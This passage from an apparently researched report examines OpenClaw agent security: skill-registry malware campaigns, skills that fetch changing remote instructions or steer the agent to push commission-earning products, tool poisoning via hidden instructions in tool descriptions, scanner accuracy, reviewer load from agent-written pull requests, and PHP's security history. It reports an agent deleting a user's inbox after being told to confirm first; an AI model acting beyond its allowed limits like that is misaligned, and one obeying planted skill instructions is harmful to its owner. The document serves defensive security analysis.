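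The defence also assumes that owners know what their settings do, but there is a good deal of evidence that some don't. In February, Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, whereas an approval setting would have used ordinary code to block the commands. OpenClaw's security check looks for sandboxes that are configured but turned off, which suggests that the developers expect people to wrongly believe they are protected. Few informed owners would leave an agent open to strangers, yet the scans described earlier found thousands that were exposed.

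Commenters give good advice when they recommend running OpenClaw in a container, but an owner who does so without also setting up a login could end up more exposed. According to OpenClaw, its ready-made container images accept outside connections by default, unlike an ordinary installation.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes three obstacles for people without technical training. They may not know that a danger exists, may not know what to do about it, or may be unable to carry out the instructions. The argument is based on earlier research rather than a survey of OpenClaw's users. It relies partly on a 1999 experiment by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, in which most of the 12 participants failed to sign and encrypt an email correctly in 90 minutes using software that had a reputation for being easy to use. The accompanying remedy is a skill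 that checks and tightens OpenClaw's settings, which the owner has to install as one more extension.

It is unclear what share of owners made an informed choice, but a strict default would affect informed and uninformed owners differently. After the March release, an owner who knew about the setting could restore the missing tools with a single command. Tightening a loose set-up takes several decisions about containers, credentials and network access, which an inexperienced owner may not know to make. However, CoClaw's article argues that newcomers judge an agent in their first few minutes, and that some will leave if it can't act, before they learn about the command.

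## How open skill registries outgrow their checks

Adding a skill is the quickest way to make a new agent more useful, but a stranger usually wrote the skill, and it works with whatever access the agent already has. An owner who kept OpenClaw's default settings is therefore letting that stranger direct a program that can run any command, so the owner's security depends heavily on who reviewed the skill beforehand.

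### One skill from upload to use

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) divides a skill's life into writing, storage in a registry, retrieval, selection, execution and later updates. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, when an author uploads a skill to ClawHub, the registry checks that the author is entitled to the publisher name and that the files and version details are in order. It then holds the release while scanners examine it, and does not publish it if they find malicious content or fail to finish. No person has to read the skill, but the process is stricter than at the start of 2026, when authors needed no formal review, signature or statement of permissions (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*).

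A user who finds the skill sees a label such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power the skill would have. An honest calendar skill could show Review and Medium because it can change appointments. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes these labels as strong signals but "not a guarantee", and advises people to install only what they understand. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that OpenClaw's developers also tell users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them first. The last check before installation therefore falls to the user, who may not be able to read code, and 44% of ClawHub's skills contained scripts in a March count.

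Once the owner has installed the skill, the agent decides when to use it. Badhe and colleagues point out that the model decides from the skill's description and stated permissions, without seeing the steps inside. According to *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026), the skill then inherits the agent's access to files, passwords and the network. The calendar skill needs only the calendar, but on an ordinary installation it could also read the owner's tax returns. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference between what users approve and what a skill can do the "consent gap".

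ClawHub scans each new version too, but some skills fetch instructions from a website while they run, so whoever controls the site can change those instructions after the scan. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found signs of this in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills. Outside the registry, the skill for Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, checks for new instructions every few hours, so Moltbook's operator could in principle redirect the agents of 1.5 million users.

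If a skill causes problems later, users can report it, and moderators can hide it or ban its author. For honest mistakes in the code, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs users to the author, because ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills.

### What free publication brought in

Publishing on ClawHub is free. Hou and Yang counted roughly 16,800 publisher names behind the 49,592 skills in an archive copied in early April. Many people evidently had a skill to offer, and each new skill gave the next user a little more reason to choose OpenClaw. But attackers can also publish hundreds of skills for free.

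*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), the fullest measurement of the boom, reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, an increase of 95% in 91 days. Skill authors had created 63% of the June listings in March and April, and by May new listings had fallen to a fraction of the March peak. Because OpenClaw was going viral at the same time, these figures can't show how much of the growth came from easy publication.

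The June listings had 62 million downloads in total. The most popular 1% accounted for 21% of them, the most popular 10% for 46.93%, and the less popular half for 19%. The median listing had 515 downloads, which is surprisingly many for a skill that almost nobody discusses, so some of the downloads were probably automated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that some skills with substantial download numbers were malicious.

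Few ClawHub users left any visible sign of having examined the skills they downloaded. Only 1.72% of listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Almost every listing named its owner and included some automated scan result, but users could seldom tell whether anyone had read the skill.

Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of the 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve capabilities, such as running commands or using passwords. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of the skills, and signs of running commands and of network access each appeared in more than half. The search is crude, since it counts any web address as a sign of network access, and nobody has measured how often it errs. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from a formal declaration by the skill's author, so users had no dependable equivalent of the permission list that a phone shows for an app.

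Skills without feedback were no more powerful than the rest. Skills with comments showed more signs of access on average than those without, 2.92 against 2.32, perhaps because people have more to discuss about a skill that does more. The concern is that many powerful skills have had no visible scrutiny, including 42,160 with neither stars nor comments.

Registries already have figures, such as downloads, stars and the number of files, that might help them decide which skills to check. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven such figures were associated with a skill still being listed in July, and found no pattern that held up when they changed the period and the group of skills. Staying listed was a poor measure of safety anyway, because 97.5% of the listings remained and the data don't distinguish skills withdrawn by their authors from those removed by moderators.

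Outsiders also lost some ways to check skills. The public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

### ClawHavoc and later campaigns

In late January and early February 2026, attackers used ClawHub's normal publishing process to release hundreds of skills that posed as useful tools and installed password-stealing software. Researchers called the campaign ClawHavoc. According to Bhardwaj, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed, 335 of them from this campaign, and raised its count to 824 by mid-February. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, linked 314 skills to a single account.

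Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, eight of which were still available when they published. In response to the campaigns, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and in June it added screening with NVIDIA's tools.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that got past ClawHub's new scans between February and May. One had passed the audit despite closely resembling the skills in the February wave. Two others weren't malware in the usual sense. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's author commission, and the other pooled users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured the operator. A scanner that looks for known malicious files would have little to detect in either. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

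The most encouraging evidence comes from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April. By 15 July only 23 were still identifiable in the registry, and most of those were labeled malicious. A few publishers accounted for most of the 627, so banning accounts could remove many at once. It is not known how many people installed the skills during those weeks, or how quickly the same attackers returned under new names.

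### How much the scanners catch

ClawHub had three scanners in June: one built on a language model, one that applied fixed rules, and VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus products. Xiong and Zhang found that, of the 61,990 listings with a usable result from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanner was right, the researchers needed to read the exact files that had been scanned, so they kept only the 276 listings whose latest version matched, file for file, a copy archived in March. They sampled 180 of these, 80 flagged by at least one scanner and 100 flagged by none. Two people with several years of software security experience labelled each case without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements. They judged that 69 needed human review and cleared the other 111. The percentages below are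 weighted to represent all 276 listings.

| Scanner | Share of skills flagged by people that it caught (sensitivity) | Share of its flags that people agreed with | Share of skills cleared by people that it also cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

Human reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for anything that deserved further review, including privacy problems in honest skills, so a sensitivity of 61% doesn't mean that a scanner misses 39% of malware. The 276 skills had also stayed unchanged since March, which is unusual, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

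The scanners partly disagree because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared them on 67,453 skills. Of the skills ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of those it judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75%. ClawHub's verdicts draw on those same scanners, so the comparison shows how their roles differ but not which one was correct.

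In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how well six detectors recognise deliberate attacks, using 886 malicious skills, most of them written for testing, and 591 harmless ones. The best performer missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, and no registry had adopted it. ClawHub's fixed rules raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of the attacks. ClawHub now uses the rules only as background for its other checks.

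Even the best of these detectors would leave people at a large registry with many flagged skills to review. If the 627 confirmed cases were all the malicious skills in the April catalogue of 66,157, the detector would catch about 583 and miss 44 at the measured rates. It would also flag about 4,100 harmless skills, so only one flag in eight would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take a person nearly 800 hours. By contrast, scanning the whole catalogue with a cheap open model would cost under $100 at the prices Yang and colleagues report.

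Using GPT-5.4 in the same detector didn't solve this. It cost more than 400 times as much per skill, and the detector flagged 31% of harmless skills.

Many false alarms arise because useful skills do the same things as malicious ones. More than a third of those that Yang and colleagues examined involved passwords, settings or other local data. One detector blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an access key to the phone service that had issued it. Detectors built on language models also made the opposite error, often detecting an attack but then rating it too low or classifying it as harmless. Yang and colleagues rewrote the best detector's instructions to address these errors, and its results improved in eight of nine tests.

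### Why studies report such different rates

NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it had audited when Yang and colleagues collected its reports. Other studies report rates below 1%, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 84,560 on ClawHub | Scanner advised against installing | 45.8% |
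| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 on two other registries | Any of 14 weaknesses, deliberate or careless | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, almost all on ClawHub | Scanner found a critical issue | 13.4% |
| Koi Security, as cited by Bhardwaj | 2,857 on ClawHub | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | High-severity weakness | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 1.9% |
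| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 0.9% |

Suppose the calendar skill installs the newest version of a code library instead of a fixed one. If someone later corrupted the library, the skill would install the corrupted copy. Liu and colleagues would count the skill as vulnerable, though with low severity. Snyk would not count it as a critical issue, because its critical category covers hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads, and nobody would call the skill's author malicious. The skill would therefore raise the rate of vulnerable skills without affecting the rates of critical issues or malicious skills.

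The rates also depend on which skills were sampled. Liu and colleagues collected theirs in December 2025, before ClawHavoc, from registries that gather skills from public code repositories. They left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had vanished, and malicious skills may be more common among those, so their rate could be too low. ClawHub's skills contain scripts about three times as often as skills elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a weakness were about twice as high in skills with scripts. The two February audits of ClawHub differ because Snyk's staff didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so their 1.9% is a minimum.

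Skills that experts have confirmed as malicious can still be reclassified when they are rechecked. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that had been confirmed as malicious in an earlier survey of 98,380 skills, and agreed on 95. They judged the other 62 to be harmless, risky without ill intent, or unclear.

The number of suspicious skills falls much further when each skill is read alongside the project it belongs to. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) took 2,887 skills that two tools had flagged and compared each with the surrounding code and documentation on GitHub. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that starts and stops servers looks alarming by itself but is normal in a project for managing servers. However, the study had to leave out ClawHub's skills because they have no linked GitHub project, and a careful attacker could write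 convincing documentation. The result is good evidence that scanners exaggerate, but it is weak evidence about ClawHub, where most of the known attacks took place.

Therefore, probably about 1% of ClawHub's skills were malicious in April, and many more were careless or just powerful. The 45.8% figure mostly measures how readily the scanner flags skills. Even 1% is serious for someone who installs many skills. Someone who chose 20 at random would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.99²⁰), though real users don't choose at random and attackers try to make their skills look popular.

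Agents also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to separate programs called servers. People share these servers much as they share skills, and Liu and colleagues rate the vetting of both as minimal. An early study they cite found weaknesses in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden harmful instructions, in 5.5%. As with skills, users approve a tool based on its description. Bhardwaj notes that a server has to describe each tool's inputs and outputs but not what the tool can access, so one that offers to search files might also run commands.

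### Curated registries and signed publishers

A registry could have people review skills before listing them, as WordPress does for new plugins. Of the skills listed on ClawHub in June, 26,229 had been created in March. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken about 13,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time that month. A volunteer project could not have done this, so authors would have waited in a queue or published elsewhere.

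The loss to users might have been smaller than the loss in listings, because half of ClawHub's skills drew only a fifth of its downloads. But reviewers can't tell which submissions will become popular, and a long review queue deters good authors as well as bad ones.

Signing requires less from authors. A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, which makes impersonation harder and bans more effective. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because an attacker can sign malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* described signing for skills as proposed but not yet in place in June. For plugins, ClawHub now lets publishers link releases to a specific GitHub project and reserves each publisher's name. Both steps protect established authors and require little from newcomers.

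Registries also differ in whether they store their own copies of skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to abandoned GitHub projects, whose addresses someone else could have claimed. ClawHub mostly avoids this risk because it stores its own copies.

| Registry | How a skill gets in | Size | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Author uploads it with a GitHub account | 18,412 in March 2026 | Scanners, then moderators |
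| Skills.sh | Added when someone installs it with the site's tool | 86,800 in March 2026 | Three outside scanners |
| SkillsDirectory | Author submits it, and the site moderates | 36,109 in March 2026 | More than 50 fixed rules |
| SkillsMP | Site collects it from public repositories | Over 4 million files by late 2026 | No scanner |

The largest registry runs no scanner, which fits the idea that checks slow growth. The best candidate for an exception is SkillsDirectory, which moderated submissions and still had twice as many skills as ClawHub in March. However, its skills came from only 709 owners, compared with 7,950 on Skills.sh. Its own rules flagged 6% of its skills, compared with 46.8% flagged on ClawHub. But no one has run the same scanner on SkillsDirectory and an open registry, so we don't know whether its skills are safer.

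Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two tools on ClawHub and Skills.sh, which is the fairest comparison available. One tool flagged 17% of ClawHub's skills and 14% of those on Skills.sh, and the other flagged 39% and 27%. Skills.sh doesn't require publishers to log in, yet it had lower rates, probably because fewer of its skills contain scripts. So openness alone doesn't determine how risky a catalogue looks.

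Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, but it compared them with all of ClawHub, so popularity could explain the difference. Anthropic curates its own collection of skills, but no one has published a comparison of its safety or growth with an open registry's. The evidence doesn't yet show that any registry has achieved both open growth and reliable safety.

A registry could keep publication open and have people review only the skills that many users install. The top 1% of ClawHub's June listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of downloads. Reviewing each of them once, at half an hour per skill, would take about 325 hours, and reviewers would have to check a skill again whenever its author changed it. An attacker who faked downloads to make a skill look popular would also draw a reviewer's attention to it. The tens of thousands of less popular skills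 would still depend on scanners.

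## How a large pool of contributors helps and strains a project

Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, but only maintainers can change OpenClaw's own code. Outsiders propose changes by opening pull requests, which a maintainer reads and either merges into the program or rejects. Xiong and Zhang report that people had opened at least 54,118 pull requests on OpenClaw by mid-July 2026. A small rival or an in-house team gets far less help, but it also has far fewer proposals to review.

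### How users become contributors

Brad Groux, who heads the company Digital Meld and works mostly with Microsoft products, told GitHub that he came to OpenClaw wondering whether it had a plugin for Microsoft Teams. He is now a maintainer. A connection to Teams brings in people whose offices use it, and some of them then add connections to other products.

Until recently, only programmers could take part in this loop. Vincent Koc, the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, said that a good share of merged first-time pull requests now come from people who aren't developers. They have one specific problem, ask an agent to write a fix, and finish it with a maintainer's help.

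Companies contribute for similar reasons. An activity report from OpenClaw (2026) for 11 May lists 45 people with maintainer access, including employees of OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent, NVIDIA and Red Hat. That day, a Tencent employee improved support for Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. A company wants its products to work with the agent that most people use, so it may pay staff to make them compatible. It has much less reason to do the same for NanoClaw.

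In OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0, Rudolph counts 933 contributors, 569 of them first-timers, and more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all the project had ever merged. If each contributor gave only one working day, OpenClaw got about four years of a developer's time unpaid. A small public rival competes for the same users and can lose some of them over each connection it lacks. The insurer with its own claims agent is better off, because it needs only two or three connections, which its own programmers can write.

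Occasional contributors add variety to a project more than they add code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research on popular GitHub projects in which occasional contributors were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.7% of commits, or saved changes to the code. OpenClaw also depends on a few people for most of its code. On 11 May, Steinberger and one colleague at the foundation made 689 of the 737 commits.

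### The load on reviewers

Submissions to OpenClaw peaked in March 2026, when Xiong and Zhang counted 16,859 new pull requests, about 544 a day, and 11,211 new issues (bug reports and feature requests). At ten minutes each, reading one day's pull requests would take 91 hours, or 11 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At half an hour each, it would take 34 people. On 11 May, 28 of the 45 people with access were active, and many of them only posted a few chat messages.

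Monthly commits peaked two months after pull requests, rising from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May, then fell to 7,124 in June. Activity seems to have settled at about half its peak, since the total number of commits grew from 68,858 in mid-July to more than 80,000 by 26 August, a rate of at least 8,000 a month. Xiong and Zhang, however, take the June drop as a sign that the boom had passed.

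OpenClaw's maintainers reject or never get to most of the pull requests that outsiders send. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that pull requests rose from two a week in December to 3,400 a week in February, and that the share maintainers merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews pull requests for OpenClaw, so his employer benefits if people believe human reviewers can't keep up.

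Rudolph's figures imply a higher merge rate. If version 2.0 contained half of all merged pull requests, maintainers had merged about 16,000 before it, or roughly three in ten of the pull requests opened by mid-July. The maintainers' own work probably accounts for much of the difference, since Steinberger had 70 pull requests merged on 11 May alone. The merge rate for outside contributors was likely closer to Bathija's figure.

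More reviewers would help, but maintainers can change a program that runs commands on other people's computers, so the project has to appoint them carefully. OpenClaw's developers write in their contributing guide that they add maintainers "slowly and deliberately". In Cocoanetics' *I wish I could be an OpenClaw maintainer* (2026), a user who had been reporting and fixing bugs describes applying twice without getting an answer. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger presented the project as still relying too heavily on a few people for important decisions.

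### Code that costs nothing to send

Coding agents made pull requests easy to produce but not much easier to check. A reviewer still has to work out what the change is for, whether it breaks anything and who will maintain it. Bathija found one person who opened 106 pull requests on OpenClaw in one day, typically three seconds apart. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that some contributors had several hundred pull requests and ran automated systems that searched the project for things to fix. Steinberger calls such submissions "prompt requests".

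Good pull requests can be rejected, so the low merge rate doesn't mean that nine in ten were worthless. Bathija found six people who had independently fixed the same bug in a search feature. Maintainers need only one of those fixes, so five good pull requests would be rejected. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read a sample of 717 agent-written pull requests from many projects. Of the rejected ones, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, and 31.2% failed because of how the project organised its work. The rest had no visible reason for rejection. Somebody had to look at each pull request, whatever the reason it was rejected.

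Other projects have had the same trouble, though apparently not many. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They confirmed 1,786 in only 76 projects, a quarter of them in Hugging Face's transformers library. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May. The count is a minimum, because most maintainers probably close bad pull requests without labelling them.

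Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review code, and few rejected AI-written work on principle. They wanted a narrow change, a reason for it, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility. The researchers call the work left to reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". Some projects now have formal rules of this kind. In research that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects had a policy on AI contributions. Most of those policies allowed them, and 74% required human involvement.

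### Copied work and trust badges

The sender's record is an obvious way for a maintainer to choose among hundreds of waiting pull requests. OpenClaw gave contributors badges showing how many of their pull requests maintainers had merged. According to Koc, people copied others' submissions to earn these badges, so maintainers had to work out which version was the original. Steinberger described a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product.

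Bathija found that maintainers merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% of those from people with more than five. The difference may be due to experience, favouritism or both. But an attacker who wants to slip a harmful change into a program also benefits from a trusted name, and can earn one easily by copying other people's work.

The maintainers now look for evidence that is harder to copy, such as screenshots of a test or the contributor's conversation with the coding agent. Steinberger said nobody minds who wrote the code, but "we care if you actually thought about this feature". Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, went further and released Vouch, a system that lets people contribute only after someone has vouched for them. This keeps out automated senders, but also strangers with a fix for one specific problem, which is how the loop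 starts.

### Using agents to review agents

OpenClaw's developers have automated the first stages of review, according to the project's *Pull request review flow*. A program called Barnacle applies fixed rules and may label or close a pull request that has an empty description or no evidence of testing, or whose author has more than 20 open at once. An AI reviewer, ClawSweeper, then comments on the code. The developers treat a favourable result as supporting evidence, and a maintainer still decides whether to merge. Pull requests with no maintainer assigned can close automatically after three weeks without activity, which shortens the queue even if no one has read them.

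In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) followed maintainers of 3,937 Python projects and compared 689 who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with others who hadn't yet done so. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts took longer to merge. The number of pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's, while the number from automated accounts kept growing.

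A faster first response seems to have encouraged more submissions, and handling them used up the time saved. However, maintainers chose when to start using the reviewer, and some may have started because they expected a busy period. Most of the automated accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, so the study is weaker evidence about coding agents.

Thorough AI review also costs money. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT's maintainers built a system that runs the whole program and has eight agents examine each pull request. It was so expensive that they now use it only on very small or very large pull requests. Nicholas Tindle, one of the maintainers, still welcomes agent-written contributions because the sender has paid for the computing.

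Other projects limit contributions. Godot Engine (2026), which makes free software for building video games, called review its largest bottleneck. It announced a ban on autonomous agents and said that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to propose new features. In June, GitHub introduced a setting that lets any project cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Each limit makes a project a little more like a small one, with less to review and fewer new features from outsiders.

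### Whether many eyes make software safer

Supporters of open source have long argued that a large crowd makes up for such problems. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. But a crowd might help to find flaws without helping to fix them, and it might add new ones.

The best evidence that a large pool of contributors helps a project concerns finding flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's advisories multiplied as more researchers joined the search. But having many users doesn't guarantee that anyone looks for flaws. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, had few outside contributors and almost 1,500 unaddressed issues in 2014, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). That year, researchers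 found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in the code for two years.

Bathija adds that a large pool of contributors helps less if they all use the same few coding agents, because they will notice the same things. Five people separately found the same fault in OpenClaw's agent code. However, duplicates were a common reason for rejection before coding agents, so shared tools can't fully explain them.

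Projects with more contributors don't seem to fix flaws faster. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long about 9,800 projects took to finish fixing a flaw, counting from its publication or its first mention in any project's code.

| Type of project | Median days to a fix |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 core developers | 29 |
| 5 to 50 core developers | 20 |
| More than 50 core developers | 61 |
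| Fewer than 1,000 contributors | 24 to 28 |
| More than 1,000 contributors | 68 |
| More active | 25 |
| Less active | 64 |

These links are weak, and large projects may be slower because their code is more complicated. The data also stop in 2022, before coding agents. OpenClaw had nearly 2,000 contributors by spring, a few dozen maintainers and constant activity, which puts it in the slowest group by one measure and among the faster ones by the other two. The table is encouraging for a hardened alternative, since projects with a handful of core developers fixed flaws in half the time of those with more than 50. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) gives similar evidence from Hadoop and httpd, two Apache projects with very many developers, which took a median of about 87 days to fix flaws.

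Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, studied 31,267 reports of flaws and found that having more contributors was not associated with shorter-lived flaws. The average time between the first version with a flaw and the first version without it rose from 1,056 days to 1,956 over the study period, which began in 2017. Part of that rise is probably due to programs getting older, since only a program at least ten years old can contain a ten-year-old flaw.

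A large pool of contributors can also add flaws. Laurie Williams (2020), a software security researcher, reported that files changed by six or more developers were four times as likely to contain a vulnerability. Developers may make mistakes in code they only partly understand, but central files also attract more developers and more attackers, so the number of developers may not be the cause.

Agent-written code has so far caused less trouble after merging than critics expected. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked it for 90 days in projects with more than 100 stars and found no surge in rework. The choice of agent mattered more, as the odds that maintainers later undid a change were half as high for the best agent as for humans, and about 30% higher for the worst.

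Code review still seems to matter. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) studied 177 projects and found that each ten-point rise in the percentage of code merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance work on agent-written code. At that rate, a project that stopped reviewing half of its code would face about a third more of that work. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, though, which could explain some of the increase.

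## PHP and WordPress: security repaired after winning the market

PHP, a programming language for websites that Rasmus Lerdorf released in 1995, spread much as OpenClaw has. Beginners could get something working in an afternoon, people outside the project wrote most of the tutorials, and serious work on security came after the language became popular. WordPress, a publishing system that runs on PHP, followed the same pattern. Both are old enough to show how long security repairs take and what they break.

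### How PHP won on cheap hosting

In the 2000s, many small websites used shared hosting, in which a company rents space on one server to many customers. To put a PHP page online, a customer copied a file into a folder. In *What PHP Deployment Gets Right*, Bicking (2008) explained why this suited both hosting companies and their customers. PHP starts afresh for each page request and discards everything afterwards, so a badly written script could waste memory for a moment without affecting other customers' sites. The hosting company set up the server once, and its customers rarely had to ask it for anything.

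Bicking thought that languages such as Python and Ruby couldn't easily copy the arrangement. Python programs load large libraries written in Python, which takes too long to do for every request, whereas most of PHP's built-in functions are compiled code that all the customers share.

Some rivals weren't trying to copy PHP's support for shared hosting. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the fashionable web framework Ruby on Rails, wrote in *The deal with shared hosts* (2008) that better support for shared hosting was "not exactly a top priority" for Rails contributors because they didn't use it themselves. He suggested that unhappy customers rent their own server, from $20 a month. Gruber (2008) quoted an employee of the hosting company DreamHost who believed that PHP had succeeded by embracing shared hosting. DreamHost had an interest in saying so, since it was struggling to run Rails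 for its customers.

PHP's rivals weren't competing on security, so buyers weren't turning down a safer product. But the same arrangement made PHP both convenient and dangerous. On many shared servers, every customer's scripts ran under a single account. A contributor to the Python mailing list thread *Why PHP is so much more popular for web-development* pointed out that this let one customer read or deface files that another had uploaded through a website. Hosts could run each customer's scripts separately, but that made PHP as complicated to set up as Python.

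### A setting that took ten years to remove

Early PHP also saved programmers a step when they handled web forms. If a form had a box called "city", PHP created a variable called city in the script, containing whatever the visitor had typed. The setting that did this, register_globals, was on by default.

Visitors can send values the form never asked for. Suppose the script for a club's members' page sets a variable called "authorized" to true when someone logs in, but doesn't set it to false for everybody else. A visitor who hasn't logged in could send a value named "authorized", and the script would treat it as its own variable and show the page. The PHP Manual's *Using Register Globals* (2005) gives this example and the fix, one extra line at the start that sets the variable to false.

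PHP's developers turned the register_globals setting off by default in version 4.2.0, in 2002. The PHP manual describes this as perhaps the language's most controversial change, because many programmers did not know the setting existed and assumed PHP simply worked that way. One user wrote on PHP's bug tracker (2002) that the change had taken about two days of work to deal with. A PHP developer apologised for the inconvenience but defended the change as necessary.

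OpenClaw's stricter default of March 2026 lasted five days, while PHP's was permanent. Part of the reason may be that PHP scripts could still do everything they had done before, once programmers changed how the scripts read input. Anyone without time to do that could switch the old behaviour back on. Under OpenClaw's stricter default, an agent couldn't open files.

According to InfoQ's *PHP 5.4* (2012), the developers deprecated register_globals in 2009, announcing its removal and making PHP warn people who used it. They had first planned to remove it in PHP 6, which they never released, and instead removed it in 2012. This was ten years after the safe default was introduced, and even then the removal was easy only because hardly anyone still needed the setting. Anthony Ferrara, a PHP developer, argued later that year that no current open-source tool had relied on register_globals by the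 time it was deprecated.

### Repairs that failed or dragged on

PHP's developers tried to make shared hosting safer with a setting called safe mode, which let a script open a file only if both had the same owner. Because the check was in PHP, a customer could bypass it by using a program that didn't run on PHP. A developer who answered a question on PHP's bug tracker (2001) said safe mode gave "a false sense of security". The PHP Manual's *Safe Mode* calls the approach "architecturally incorrect", but adds that many hosting companies used it because the better alternatives weren't realistic for them. The developers also removed safe mode in 2012.

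Another protection, magic quotes, continued to have effects after PHP removed it. It was meant to prevent SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. Quotation marks usually make this possible, so PHP put a backslash before each one a visitor sent, which made the database read it as an ordinary character. But PHP did this to all input, including text that would never reach a database, so a visitor called O'Brien could see the name come back as O\'Brien. Programmers learned to detect the feature and undo its changes.

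PHP's developers removed magic quotes, which automatically added backslashes to input, in 2012. But *Magic Quotes in WordPress, and How To Get Rid of Them* (2012) explains that WordPress adds the backslashes itself, whatever PHP's settings, so that plugin authors can count on the same input on every server. Plugins came to depend on this, and by 2010, according to a message on the wp-hackers mailing list, too many expected the backslashes for anyone to remove them. WordPress's developers opened a ticket called *The Road to Magic Quotes Sanity* in 2011, and it is still open fifteen years later.

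The longest argument was over ext/mysql, PHP's original extension for connecting to MySQL databases. It dated from the era of MySQL 3.23 and didn't support encrypted connections or prepared statements, in which the program sends the command first and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Prepared statements properly prevent SQL injection, and PHP already offered two newer extensions that supported them.

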